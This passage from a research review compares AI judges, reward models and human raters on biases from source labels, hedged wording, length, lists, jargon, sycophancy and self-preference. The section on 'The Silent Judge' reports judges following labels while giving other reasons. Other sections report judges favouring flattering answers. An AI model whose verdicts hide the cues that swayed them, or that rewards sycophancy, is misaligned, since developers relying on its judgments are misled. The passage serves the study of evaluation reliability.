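The table doesn't show models ignoring labels. Every model rated both kinds of comment lower under the AI label than under the human label, by between 0.04 and 0.33 points. Nahar and colleagues repeated the test with two other prompts, one that asked for step-by-step analysis and one that cast the model as an expert in logic. The gap again ran in the same direction for every model and both kinds of comment. That makes 18 comparisons out of 18, although the same comments recur in all of them, so they are far from independent. The average gap is 0.19 points. Sun and colleagues' human participants shifted by 0.13 and the researchers called this "a robust label effect". Nahar and colleagues saw a larger shift in their models and called them stable. (Both scales run from 1 to 5, but they measure different things, so the comparison is rough.)

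The verdicts differ mostly because of statistical power. Nahar and colleagues found a significant overall effect of the label on the models' ratings (*p* < .001), but no significant difference between any particular pair of labels after correcting for multiple comparisons. Each model rated only 48 fallacious and 48 sound comments under each label. The researchers ran every rating three times, but with the models' randomness set to the minimum, so the repeats added little information. An experiment of this size will easily detect the 0.95-point shift that people showed but will often miss a 0.2-point shift.

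The two studies still disagree about how much labels affect people, whose ratings moved by 0.13 in the health study and by up to 0.95 in Nahar and colleagues' study. The different questions they asked don't explain this, because labels should matter more for trust, which the health study measured, than for logic. A reader who can't check a medical claim has good reason to care who made it, whereas the logic of an argument is all on the page. Nahar and colleagues also asked people how far they trusted the commenter, and got 3.69 under the human label and 2.93 under the AI label, a gap almost six times as large as in the health study.

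The design of the experiments probably matters more. Sun and colleagues' participants saw both labels during a session, so they could notice the label changing and try to be fair, whereas Nahar and colleagues' participants saw only one. The quality of the text also matters, because people's ratings of sound comments hardly depended on the label. The health answers were presumably mostly decent, so raters would have had fewer flaws to excuse because of a label.

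Models and people differ in which arguments the label affects most. For the three models, the average gap between ratings under the human and AI labels was 0.27 on sound comments and 0.14 on fallacious ones. People forgave bad arguments that they thought came from a human, whereas models marked down good arguments that they were told came from an AI. The no-label column fits this. The models' ratings without a label were close to those under the human label, as they were with Sun and colleagues' meaningless tag, while people rated unlabelled fallacies slightly more harshly than those with an AI label. The models' shifts are small, so this is only a hypothesis, but two experiments with different texts point to it. If it holds up, models share people's bias towards text labelled as human, but the bias follows a different pattern.

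Prompt wording seems to matter less than one might expect. Nahar and colleagues' alternative prompts made the models stricter on average but left the gap between labels about the same. However, the human raters had a short introduction to logical fallacies that the models' prompts lacked, and the models might have separated good comments from bad more sharply with one.

Source labels may sway AI judges much more when they choose between texts than when they rate them. *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025) labeled texts with the names of AI models, sometimes falsely. The name "Claude" raised scores and the name "Gemini" lowered them, regardless of who wrote the text. False labels shifted the judges' choice of the best text by up to 50 percentage points, but shifted their ratings of specific qualities such as coherence by at most 12. Both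 of the 2026 experiments used ratings, while much preference data comes from choosing between two answers, so those experiments may understate the effect of labels on such data.

The kind of text also matters, and not in a simple way. In *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026), Claude scored a text about chess 0.77 higher when the label named a rival model, while on another text Gemini scored rival-labelled versions 0.28 lower. The study traces the bias to the combination of label and document, and finds it in both human-written and AI-written texts. An average over health answers or news comments may therefore be a poor guide to the next subject. (Labels that name the judge itself as the author have an effect of their own: Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, found that models inflate scores under them.)

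### Judges that follow a label without mentioning it

In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) tested whether a developer could detect a label's influence on an AI judge by reading the reasons the judge usually gives. They asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash to judge 100 pairs of answers to everyday questions from a Reddit forum and 100 pairs of short stories. After each pair they added a sentence about each text, for instance that "a human expert in the field" had written one and that the other came from an unknown source. Then they swapped the sentences and asked again.

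GPT-4o chose the first answer 62% of the time when that answer had the expert label, and 44% of the time when the second answer had it. This 18-point shift compares with 7 points for a plain "human author" label in the same test. From most to least preferred, the sources were experts, humans, language models and unknown sources. The expert label appeared only in this test, with GPT-4o and the Reddit questions, so its top rank rests on 100 pairs. Some of the smaller differences, such as Gemini's 3-point preference for humans over unknown sources, amount to a net change of three verdicts and could easily be noise.

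Labels sometimes had larger effects on choices between stories. Gemini chose the first story 83% of the time when the labels credited it to a human and the second to a language model, and 61% when the labels were swapped. Date labels also affected choices. GPT-4o chose the first answer to a Reddit question 42% of the time when it was labeled 1950 and the other answer 2025, and 72% when the dates were swapped.

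None of the judges' reasons mentioned a label in any condition. The judges cited clarity, fluency and completeness instead, so a person checking their reasons would have had no sign that the labels were involved. This omission matters more than whether the judges should have followed the labels. A judge could have defended giving some weight to a label on a factual question, since an expert's answer is more likely to be right, and a 2025 answer about science is more likely to be up to date than a 1950 one. It is much harder to see why a story should be better for being written in 2025, yet GPT-4o's preference for the newer story was still 16 points. The prompt asked for the verdict before the reason, which probably encourages judges to leave the labels out.

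Marioriyad and colleagues had no human raters, but people are also bad at reporting what swayed them. In the study by Nahar and colleagues, participants were about equally confident in their ratings under every label, including labels that misled them.

*Faithful or Fabricated?* found something similar in five small open models judging summaries. In most of its tests, the same model had paraphrased both summaries, so neither was much better than the other. The judges changed 76% to 85% of their verdicts when the false labels they had first seen were replaced with the true ones. Asking a model to judge again can be enough to change its verdict, so the labels may not account for all of these changes. But the judges would not have changed their verdicts so readily if they had held a firm view of the two nearly identical texts.

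### References and other marks of good evidence

A developer can usually remove a label before judging. References are harder to deal with, because they are part of the answer and because a genuine one is a point in its favour. In 2024 Guiming Hardy Chen and colleagues compared people and models as judges of the same material in *Humans or LLMs as the Judge?*. Nahar and colleagues summarise the outcome as showing that both can be susceptible to misinformation and to authority cues. The models are now several generations old, so the study says little about today's judges. Its lasting contribution is to show that this weakness was never peculiar to machines. (Some tests write an expert's endorsement into a wrong maths answer, which is closer to an appeal to the grader.)

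*What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (Wan, Wallace and Klein, 2024) provides evidence to the contrary. The researchers collected questions with conflicting answers online, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, and real web pages on both sides. They showed a model one page arguing yes and one arguing no, asked it the question, and recorded which page its answer agreed with. A page's win rate is the share of these comparisons in which the model agreed with it, across both page orders and at least five opposing pages.

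They then edited pages to see what raised the win rate, using the addition of "Thanks for reading!" at the end as a control. Adding scientific references or rewriting the page in a more objective tone did no better than the control, and sometimes did worse. Opening the page with a sentence that said it was about the question, followed by the question itself, raised the win rate substantially. Preferring relevant pages is reasonable, because a page that addresses the question directly is often better evidence, but a sentence that only claims relevance adds no evidence, so a model that responds to it is being swayed.

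Wan and colleagues conclude that models ignore features that people value, but their comparison with people is loose because it relies on earlier studies of how people judge websites. Participants in those studies never saw the pages given to the models. The models, which included GPT-4 and Llama 2, are also old. The prompt told them to use only the information in the text, which might have led them to disregard references they couldn't look up.

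Wan and colleagues' result doesn't contradict the finding that fake references sway judges, because the tasks differ. A model answering a question uses a page as a source of information, while a judge choosing the better answer is assessing the text itself, and good texts are expected to have references. When Wan and colleagues asked models to rate how convincing a page was on a five-point scale, the ratings had little to do with which pages the models sided with when answering. A judge's score for persuasiveness may therefore be a poor guide to what would change the same model's answer.

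A 2026 benchmark offers a finer measure of what changes a model's answer. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) gives a model a scientific hypothesis, for example that a drug reduces the activity of some gene, and then earlier results one at a time. After each result, the model states the probability *p* that the hypothesis is true. The weight of result *k* is

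$$w_k=\ln\frac{p_k}{1-p_k}-\ln\frac{p_{k-1}}{1-p_{k-1}}.$$

A result that moves the model from 50% to 73% has a weight of about 1, as does one that moves it from 95% to 98%. Testers can therefore compare how strongly evidence affects a model whether its initial confidence is low or high. The benchmark also records whether direct experimental evidence supports each hypothesis, so testers can distinguish justified confidence from confidence based on the wrong results, which they can't do from a win rate.

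### Hedged and confident wording

People giving advice signal authority through tone as well as credentials. Developers want models to admit uncertainty, and a judge that marks answers down for hedging works against that aim. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?*, took 2,000 answers to trivia-style questions and had GPT-4o write a hedged version ("I'm not sure, but...") and a confident version ("I am confident that...") of each. Human checkers corrected the unnatural ones. Each judge then saw the question, a reference answer and one version, and marked that version correct or incorrect. The added phrase did not affect whether the answer was right.

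GPT-4o accepted 92.7% of one set of correct answers when they were stated plainly and 73.7% when they were hedged. For Llama-3-8B, a small open model from Meta, the rate fell from 95.0% to 47.8%. Most judges favored the plain version, with the confident version slightly behind and the hedged version last.

Nine people did the same marking on a sample of 100 answers, with three people marking each version. They were right 87.3% of the time on the plain and confident versions and 87.0% on the hedged version, a difference of one verdict out of 300. GPT-4o's accuracy, pooled across correct and incorrect answers to make it comparable, fell about ten points, from 89.6% on plain answers to 79.7% on hedged ones.

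Hedging swayed most of the AI judges but not the human raters, as the artefact view predicts. GPT-4-Turbo, however, was as steady as the humans, with a pooled accuracy of 87.7% on plain answers and 87.9% on hedged ones. The human result covers only raters who had the correct answer and just had to compare responses with it. Raters choosing between two answers without a key might well prefer the one that sounds sure, and most preference labels are collected that way.

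Some of the penalty may also be a fair response to odd wording. One hedged answer in the test set began "I cannot provide a definitive answer" and then gave one. A confident answer stated that 5 seconds is "very confidently the same as" 5,000 milliseconds. A strict marker could object to either for reasons unrelated to certainty, although the human markers evidently didn't.

Hedging can reverse an AI judge's ranking of two models. Lee and colleagues had Llama-3-70B compare answers by GPT-4o with answers by the weaker GPT-3.5, and it preferred GPT-4o's 58.6% of the time. After they added hedges to GPT-4o's answers only, the figure fell to 22.8%.

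*Faithful or Fabricated?* tested tone in a different way in 2026, by rewriting one of two summaries to sound more assertive without changing its facts. The judges' verdicts shifted towards the assertive version by 4 to 11 percentage points, and by 8 to 14 points when the prompt told them to assess accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency in turn, possibly because assessing each criterion separately gives a judge more chances to reward an assured tone. The study had no human raters, reported no margins of error and used small models as judges. Its result is compatible with Lee and colleagues' because the two tests changed different things. An assertive summary makes its claims without qualification, as most good writing does, whereas "I am very confident that" is a remark about the writer, which a judge may reasonably consider irrelevant.

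## Length, formatting and technical language

Length, layout and vocabulary are part of the answer itself, unlike a source label, which a developer can delete before evaluation. Each of them sometimes makes an answer better, so it is harder to tell when they are swaying an evaluator. The best evidence comes from Bharadwaj and colleagues, who showed the same pairs of answers to people, reward models and AI judges.

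### Five features on the same pairs

Bharadwaj and colleagues tested length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy (agreeing with users and validating their opinions), using 100 questions for each. For length, lists and jargon, they took one-sentence questions from Chatbot Arena, a website where people put a question to two models and vote for the better answer. For sycophancy, they generated questions containing an opinion the model could agree with, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?" For vagueness, they used questions about language-technology research because they considered vague answers to scientific questions clearly worse.

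GPT-4o answered every question and produced both versions in each pair by the double rewrite, adding the feature and then removing it. Since it wrote both, a taste for its prose can't explain a preference between them. (The instruction printed for removing lists is the one for removing flattery. This is probably a slip in the appendix, because people preferred the list version about nine times in ten, which would be odd if both versions had been lists.)

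Three people judged each pair. The researchers paid online participants in the United States and Britain to judge four of the features, but judged the vagueness pairs themselves because the questions needed expertise. The machine evaluators were four open reward models, all trained on the same preference dataset, and three AI judges: GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

The table shows how often people and reward models preferred the version with the added feature, and how often the reward models disagreed with the human majority.

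| Feature added | People | Reward models | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists | about 90% | 89.5% | about 15% |
| Length | 33.7% | 60.1% | at most about 44% |
| Jargon | 20.9% | 47.5% | over 50% |
| Vagueness | much lower than reward models | about 61% | over 50% |
| Sycophancy | about 50% | a little below people | 40.6% |

Averaged over the five features, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. (The limit for length follows from that average and the other four figures.)

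These rates mean little without a baseline. Suppose two evaluators prefer the version with the feature in shares *a* and *b* of the pairs, and their choices are otherwise unrelated. They will disagree on

$$a(1-b)+b(1-a)$$

of the pairs. For lists, with both shares at 0.895, that comes to 19%, so the 15% that Bharadwaj and colleagues observed is only slightly better than no relationship at all. People and reward models agree about lists mainly because both nearly always choose them.

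For jargon, the formula gives 48.5%, and the reward models did slightly worse. Their preferences would not have helped anyone guess which version people preferred. Always picking the plain version would have matched the majority on 79% of pairs. For length, the formula gives 53%, and the real figure was clearly lower. The reward models could partly predict which long answers people would accept, although they accepted far too many.

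The human figures in the table are majority votes, which exaggerate individual raters' preferences. If each rater had a 30% chance of choosing the jargon version, a majority of three would choose it 21.6% of the time, close to the figure in the table. Individual raters may therefore have disliked jargon less than the table suggests, though even a 30% rate would be 17 points below the reward models' rate. Each human figure also comes from only about 90 pairs with a clear majority and could be off by up to ten points either way.

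### Longer answers

People chose the padded version in only a third of the pairs, yet in everyday use they seem to favour longer answers. Dekoninck, Baader and Vechev (2024), in *POLYRATING*, estimated how much. Chatbot rankings, like chess ratings, apply the Bradley–Terry formula to whole competitors. Dekoninck and colleagues let the rating of model *m* vary with the features of each answer,

$$R^m = R^m_{\text{base}}+\sum_j \alpha_j f_j ,$$

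where *f*ⱼ measures a feature such as length and *α*ⱼ is the number of rating points that one unit of it is worth. Each model has its own base rating, so the length term doesn't merely reflect a tendency of better models to write more. They fitted the formula to votes on Chatbot Arena, where the person who asked the question does the judging, and separately to AI judges' verdicts on WildBench, a benchmark.

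The difference in length between two answers was worth 41 points on average with people and 48 with AI judges. For scale, 50 points separated the best model on Chatbot Arena from the tenth best. A lead of Δ points converts to a chance of winning by

$$P=\frac{1}{1+10^{-\Delta/400}},$$

so between two otherwise equal models, the one with the longer answer would win 55.9% of the time with people and 56.9% with AI judges. (The paper prints the formula with *e* in place of 10, which would give 52.6% and 53.0%. The ratings themselves appear to be on the Chatbot Arena scale, which uses 10.)

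These averages understate the difference between people and AI judges, because the answers that the AI judges compared differed less in length. The coefficient for length was 252 for the AI judges and 131 for people. If the AI judges' answers had differed in length as much as those on Chatbot Arena, length would have been worth about 79 points with the AI judges, for a 61% chance of winning.

Dekoninck and colleagues did not use matched pairs, and the two sets of verdicts cover different questions and answers. Some of the 41 points must be a fair reward for content, since longer answers on Chatbot Arena usually contain more information. Padded answers add only words, which may be why Bharadwaj and colleagues' raters disliked them. The raters' strict instructions may also have contributed, since casual voters on a website don't have to justify each choice.

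AI judges also differ from one another in their preference for length. *Judging the Judges* scored five judges on whether they preferred expanded answers, where zero means no preference. A Llama model and two Gemini models preferred longer answers, with scores from +0.24 to +0.44. GPT-4o was close to neutral at −0.04, and Claude Sonnet 4 leaned towards shorter answers at −0.12. All five favoured the longer answer when length mattered, choosing a complete answer over a truncated one 88% to 100% of the time.

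In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), a fixed string of meaningless padding still had a measurable effect on even the more capable judges.

### Noticing length and rewarding it

*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, June 2026) seems to offer further evidence that length sways AI judges more than people. Three AI judges (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) rated 2,500 answers from 25 models for verbosity and four other traits, and 151 people rated a sample of 300 of those answers. Across the 25 models, verbosity ratings correlated with the number of words per answer at *r* = .87 for the AI judges and .44 for people. Contreras calls this an instance of the known verbosity bias.

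But the judges were asked to rate verbosity, so their ratings should depend on word count. A length bias means giving long answers credit for something else, such as being helpful or correct. The same judges also rated responsiveness, the trait in the study closest to general helpfulness, and those ratings correlated only weakly with length and formatting (at most .16 in size across the 2,500 answers). These judges therefore didn't reward length much, at least when they rated answers one at a time.

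Much of the gap between .87 and .44 is probably noise in the human ratings. The judges rated about 100 answers per model and people about a dozen, which gave a median of 37 ratings for each model. Contreras estimated the reliability of the human verbosity scores at only .31, where 1 would mean that a second group of raters would reproduce them exactly. Unreliable scores correlate less with everything, and the usual correction divides by the square root of the reliability:

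$$\frac{.44}{\sqrt{.31}}\approx .79.$$

The same correction raises the correlation between people's and judges' verbosity ratings from .53 to .95. Both results are rough, because an estimate of reliability from 25 models is imprecise, but they suggest that people and AI judges largely agree about which models are wordy. They may weigh the signs of wordiness a little differently. People's ratings followed the number of disclaimers (.41) about as closely as the number of words, while judges' ratings followed the number of words far more closely than the number of disclaimers (.48).

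### Lists and markdown

Bharadwaj and colleagues found that people and reward models were closest on lists. Among AI judges, formatting was the strongest bias in *Judging the Judges*, at 0.10 to 0.76 depending on the judge, while the effect of answer order was never above 0.04. The judges mostly preferred markdown, the markup that produces headings, bold type and bullet points, to plain prose. Scores like these measure how strong a judge's preference is, and people might have the same preference.

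People liked the lists in Bharadwaj and colleagues' study, but that may depend on the material. The benefits of exercise, one of the study's examples, fall naturally into a list, while some material doesn't. Human raters may be responding to whether the format suits the content, which an AI judge that always favors markdown would not take into account.

*Auditing the Judge*, released in November 2026 by researchers at Microsoft and Yonsei University, uses human verdicts to find biases in AI judges instead of starting from a ready-made list. The researchers looked for features of the answers that would explain why people and AI judges disagreed. They studied 1,830 unanimous mismatches from five public preference datasets, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-4o Reversed Judgments in 39.4% of List Rewrites*. To measure how strongly each feature affected the verdict, they rewrote answers and counted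 how often the verdict changed.

| Feature changed | Average reversal rate |
|---|---|
| Comprehensive list format | 28.6% |
| Focus on implementation | 19.6% |
| Professional tone | 15.4% |
| Technical jargon | 8.3% |
| Narrative structure | 7.9% |

GPT-4o was especially sensitive to lists, reversing 39.4% of its verdicts. In a test on different cases, it reversed 36.6% when answer length changed.

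A study that searches only disagreements between AI judges and people misses the weaknesses they share. If padding fools both, they agree, and the case never enters the search. The five features therefore cover only points where the two differ. Disagreements alone also can't establish that a feature matters. Suppose AI judges disagree with unanimous raters on 150 of 1,000 pairs, and that they chose a list in 60 of those 150, or 40%. If they also chose a list in 340 of the 850 pairs where they agreed with the raters, that share is 40% too, so they chose lists no more often when they disagreed with people.

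The researchers avoided this second problem by measuring the strength of each feature on cases where judges and people had agreed. Reversal rates would probably have been higher on the disagreements, because a judge already misled by a list is likely to reverse its verdict when the list is removed. But using only agreements introduces a different bias. The judge starts from the same verdict as people, so every reversal counts as a departure from the human view and none can count as a correction. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, which included both agreements and disagreements, many of the reversals were corrections.

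A reversal also doesn't show that people would have kept their original verdicts. If people think a list improves an answer, as they did for most of Bharadwaj and colleagues' pairs, many of them would change their verdicts too. A "comprehensive" list may also cover more than the original answer, which is a good reason to prefer it.

The lowest rates in the table may not reflect any bias. Ye and colleagues found that judges contradict themselves in 7.5% to 14.4% of cases when given the same prompt twice, and *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) similarly reports that meaningless noise in the text can flip some verdicts. The rates for jargon and narrative structure fall within Ye and colleagues' range, and the rate for professional tone is barely above it. The clear cases of bias are lists and a focus on implementation.

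GPT-4o's 36.6% reversal rate for length is compatible with its near-neutral score in *Judging the Judges*, which measures net preference. A reversal rate counts every change of verdict, while a net preference subtracts the judge's choices of the shorter answer from its choices of the longer one. A judge that rewards extra length on some questions and punishes it on others can have a high reversal rate and no net preference. A model trained against such a judge would not learn simply to write more, even though the judge is sensitive to length.

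### Jargon, dense prose and vagueness

In one example from Bharadwaj and colleagues, the plain answer is that exercise helps maintain healthy blood pressure and body weight, and the jargon version is that physical activity facilitates "hemodynamic homeostasis" and promotes "adipocyte lipolysis". Most people disliked this kind of rewriting, but the reward models were roughly indifferent to it, preferring the jargon version in 47.5% of pairs.

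That aversion is probably specific to ordinary readers with ordinary questions. GPT-4o was told to write for "a technically proficient audience", and a specialist might have welcomed some of what it wrote. Jargon did much better in the reward models' training data, where human raters slightly favoured it, perhaps because jargon in natural text tends to come with expertise.

*POLYRATING* points to the same conclusion using a quite different method. It estimated the effects of an answer's readability, formality and repetitiveness, again from Chatbot Arena votes and AI verdicts.

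| Feature | With people | With AI judges |
|---|---|---|
| Length | +41 | +48 |
| Readability | +11 | −4 |
| Formality | −15 | −4 |
| Repetition | −5 | +9 |
| Positive sentiment | +8 | +0.4 |

People favoured answers that were easy to read and penalized formal and repetitive ones, whereas the AI judges leaned slightly towards denser and more repetitive text. The effects are small. An 11-point advantage for readability raises the chance of winning to 51.5%, and a 4-point penalty lowers it to 49.4%. Repetition changes the odds by about one point in each direction. The models and judges date from 2024 or earlier, so the figures indicate the general pattern better than they describe current judges.

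Two comparisons using different methods both found that people object to dense, technical prose more than models do. Jargon seems to have a weak effect on AI judges, given the 8.3% reversal rate in *Auditing the Judge*. The failure was larger in the four reward models, but that might be because they were all trained on the same data collection.

The results on vagueness are harder to interpret, because Bharadwaj and colleagues' instructions changed the content of the answers as well as their style. They told GPT-4o to touch briefly on a wider range of aspects in the vague version, and to cover the aspect most relevant to the question in depth in the specific version. The reward models preferred the vague answer in about 61% of pairs and disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the pairs. Bharadwaj and colleagues report that AI judges also did badly on this test.

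One question was about how researchers had studied clarification questions, which a system asks when a request is ambiguous. The vague answer listed data, methods, evaluation, applications and future directions with little detail. The specific one described neural networks and dialogue systems. Since the question called for an overview, a judge could reasonably give some credit for breadth.

The human standard for vagueness is also weaker than for the other features. The three raters were the researchers themselves, who had already decided that preferring the vague answer would be "a clear flaw". Their agreement was the highest for any feature, but three people who share a hypothesis can be expected to agree. Independent experts might still have sided with them, since an empty answer is a poor one, but the size of the gap is less certain than for jargon or length, where the raters had no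 stake in the result.

### Sycophantic answers

AI judges and reward models differ most clearly on sycophancy. The three AI judges chose the sycophantic version in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs, while people chose it about half the time and the reward models slightly less often than people. GPT-4o wrote these versions and was told not to be "over the top", so the judges were responding to fairly mild agreement with the user.

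The 40.6% disagreement casts doubt on Bharadwaj and colleagues' view that reward models mirror human tendencies, which they base on the similar rates for models and people. If the human majority's choices were split evenly between the two options, an evaluator whose choices were unrelated to people's would disagree with the majority half the time. The reward models matched people's choices only slightly more often than that.

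It is not obvious why AI judges and reward models differ. An AI judge is a chatbot, and may treat validating the user as part of a good reply because its own training rewarded it for doing so. A reward model has been trained further on preference labels. The test format could also matter, since a judge reads both answers together and a reward model scores each one alone.

The human figure probably understates how well flattery works on people, because Bharadwaj and colleagues' raters read praise for a stranger's opinion of modern art, which few of them would have taken personally. On Chatbot Arena, where people judge answers to their own questions, a positive tone raised ratings by a few points, but it hardly raised them with AI judges. A fair test would have people judge responses to their own opinions.

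### Which features transfer

In Bharadwaj and colleagues' pairs, people favoured lists by a wide margin, were evenly split on sycophancy, and mostly rejected padding and jargon. The reward models also favoured lists most, but they preferred padding to plain answers and were close to neutral on jargon and sycophancy. Sycophancy was one of the features the AI judges favoured most. Only lists kept their place in the ranking, whereas the inheritance view predicts that people and machines would rank all these features alike.

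Like people, AI judges and reward models prefer lists, though the disagreements behind *Auditing the Judge* suggest that AI judges sometimes apply this preference where people wouldn't. They also share people's preference for longer answers when the extra words add content. When the extra words add nothing, people tend to dislike them, but reward models and many AI judges still reward the length. AI judges and reward models don't share the human dislike of jargon and dense prose, and the findings on sycophancy differ between the two.

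AI judges can also agree more with one another than with people. In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026), three AI judges agreed with one another on about 80% of pairs and with people on about 70%, on prompts without a single correct answer. Noise in people's votes explains part of the gap, but the results on padding and jargon suggest that preferences shared by AI judges also contribute.

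## Preference for machine-written text and for a judge's own text

Length, labels and lists all sway people to some degree, so a machine that responds to them may have learned to do so from people. A preference for text written by language models is the clearest candidate for a weakness that people lack. A judge might prefer machine-written text whichever model wrote it, prefer text that it wrote itself, or raise its score when a label names it as the author. Any of these can occur without the others, so experiments that don't separate them are hard to interpret.

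### Machine-written and human-written text

The main comparison with people comes from *AI-AI Bias*, which Laurito, Davis and colleagues published in its final form in 2025. They collected human-written texts about 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films, and had models write their own versions. For a product, GPT-4 first reduced the human description to a list of features, and a model then wrote a new description from the list. For a paper, the model read everything except the abstract and wrote its own abstract. For a film, the model got only the title and the year.

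The judges had to recommend one of two products, papers or films, not say which text was better. Both texts in a pair described the same item, and the judges saw each pair twice, once in each order. Thirteen research assistants, six for each kind of item, did the same task without knowing who had written each text. The table shows how often each group chose the item with the machine-written text.

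| Item | GPT-4's text: models | GPT-4's text: people | GPT-3.5's text: models | GPT-3.5's text: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 89% | 36% | 66% | 29% |
| Papers | 78% | 61% | 60% | 49% |
| Films | 70% | 58% | 56% | 57% |

People and models clearly had opposite preferences only on products. On papers and films, both leaned towards GPT-4's text, the models more strongly.

Some models tended to choose whichever item came first, and this hides part of their preference. Suppose a model takes the first item automatically in 47% of cases and otherwise picks the machine-written text 88% of the time. Showing every pair in both orders makes the automatic choices split evenly, so it ends up with the machine text in

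$$0.47\times 0.5+0.53\times 0.88\approx 70\%$$

of cases. It also chooses the first item about 73% of the time, which is GPT-4's actual rate on films. Swapping the order removes the unfairness to either text but not this dilution.

Laurito and colleagues argue that quality can't explain why AI judges prefer machine-written text more often than people do. An advertisement's prose style is weak evidence of the product's quality, and if machine prose did signal quality, people should have noticed it too. The researchers therefore treat the rate at which people prefer machine-written text as the most that quality could justify, and count only the AI judges' excess over that rate as bias.

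That ceiling rests on six people per item type, and Laurito and colleagues call it preliminary. It may also be too low. In the 2024 version of *AI-AI Bias*, the researchers counted "no preference" answers in the human totals but dropped the models' undecided answers. Leaving out the "no preference" answers would have raised the human rates by 2 to 8 points. If the final figures follow the same rule, the 12-point gap on films could nearly disappear, though the 53-point gap on products would remain large. Models might also notice merits that people miss. In the 2024 version, the researchers concede that models could be better shoppers than people, and that an abstract's style is fair evidence about the style of the paper.

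The 2024 version also breaks the results down by model. GPT-4 chose products with its own descriptions 88% of the time. GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 70B chose products with GPT-4's descriptions 89% of the time, and Mixtral did so 95% of the time. GPT-3.5 chose its own descriptions less often, 74% of the time. The models seem to share a preference, which agrees with the later reanalysis that found no detectable extra preference for a model's own output.

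A shared preference for machine-written text can still do harm in practice. Laurito and colleagues worry about a "gate tax" on people who can't pay for a model to write their pitch. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) examine the question for job applications, which models may both write and screen, in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*.

### A judge's own text

A preference for one's own text is harder to measure, because the judge's answers may really be better. If GPT-4o scores its own answers above those of a small open model, it is probably right. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, used human scores to allow for this. Nine models answered 596 prompts, and trained annotators, three to an answer, scored the results on six qualities such as helpfulness and conciseness. The nine models then scored the same answers, and the researchers fitted a regression:

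$$\tilde S=\alpha+\delta_j+\beta_j S+\gamma_j\,\mathbb 1(\text{own})+\lambda_{F(j)}\,\mathbb 1(\text{family})+\eta_d+\epsilon.$$

Here *S̃* is judge *j*'s score for an answer and *S* is the average human score. *δ*ⱼ allows for a lenient or harsh judge, *β*ⱼ is how closely the judge's scores follow the human ones, and *η* allows for qualities on which everyone scores high. *γ*ⱼ is the bonus the judge gives its own answers, and *λ* is the bonus for answers by other models from the same developer. With *β* = 0.8, *γ* = 0.25 and the other terms at zero, an answer that people score at 0.5 gets 0.4 if another model wrote it and 0.65 if the judge did.

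The GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers. Two older Claude models showed almost no such preference, and Llama 3 8B was biased against its own answers. GPT and Claude judges also favoured answers from related models. The effects are small, around 0.02 on a scale where most averages lie between 0.9 and 1, but GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet differ by about that much, so a bias of this size could reverse their ranking.

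Noise in the human scores could produce some of the same pattern. Agreement between the annotators averaged 0.28 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Alpha can look poor when nearly all scores are high, as they were here, so this is a rough guide. By the usual formula, the average of three such annotators has a reliability of 3 × 0.28 / (1 + 2 × 0.28), or about 0.54. Suppose a judge has no self-preference and scores true quality exactly, and its own answers really are better than the rest by *D*. Because the human scores are noisy, the regression would attribute only 0.54*D* to quality, and the other 0.46*D* would appear as self-preference. If *D* is 0.04, the false bonus is about 0.018. The same effect would make a judge whose answers are worse than the rest appear biased against them.

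Spiliopoulou and colleagues acknowledge that variable human ratings can inflate their estimates. Their results held when they used other models' scores as the reference, which suggests that noise isn't the only cause, though models may share preferences. Noise also can't explain Llama 3 8B's bias against its own text. That bias was concentrated on faithfulness, where people saw hardly any difference between the models.

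In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested newer models without using human scores. Twenty models answered 100 prompts, and GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored every answer out of 10. Two answers to the same prompt counted as equal in quality if their average scores were within 0.25. Each of the twenty models then compared its own answer with those of equal quality, judging each pair in both orders. They recorded how often a model chose its own answer in both orders, then subtracted a baseline rate, which was how often it chose a pre-selected answer in both orders when other models had written the pair.

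| Judge | Chose own answer in both orders | Baseline | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat (Meituan) | 74.1% | 43.4% | +30.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 56.6% | 34.1% | +22.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (March 2025) | 39.5% | 37.1% | +2.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 11.9% | 27.1% | −15.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3% | 42.2% | −22.9 |

Eight models favoured their own answers, nine disfavoured them, and three were close to neutral. Skill at judging did not predict fairness. LongCat, the most biased, was also the best at spotting the better answer when the gap in quality was large (87 of 100 pairs). Seven of the twenty did poorly on that check, and four of those were near chance, including strong reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1. The prompt required a single-letter answer, which may not suit models that reason at length, so the bias scores of these seven mean little. Among the other thirteen, six favoured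 their own answers, four disfavoured them, and three were close to neutral.

The baseline removes less than Yang and colleagues intend. Because either answer in a pair can be the pre-selected one, the baseline averages half the share of pairs on which the judge gives the same verdict in both orders. This corrects for judges that choose by position but not for taste, so a judge that likes bullet points and writes in them will still appear to favour itself. The standard of equal quality is also loose, since the two scoring models differed by an average of 0.54 points on the same answer, more than twice the tolerance. The breakdown by task doesn't match the totals either. One Qwen model scores at least +0.47 on each of the three main task types but only +0.12 overall.

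Even with those reservations, the difference between +31 and −23 points is too large to dismiss. Because the effect runs in both directions, a single "self-preference bias" describes language models poorly.

### How much self-preference is guesswork

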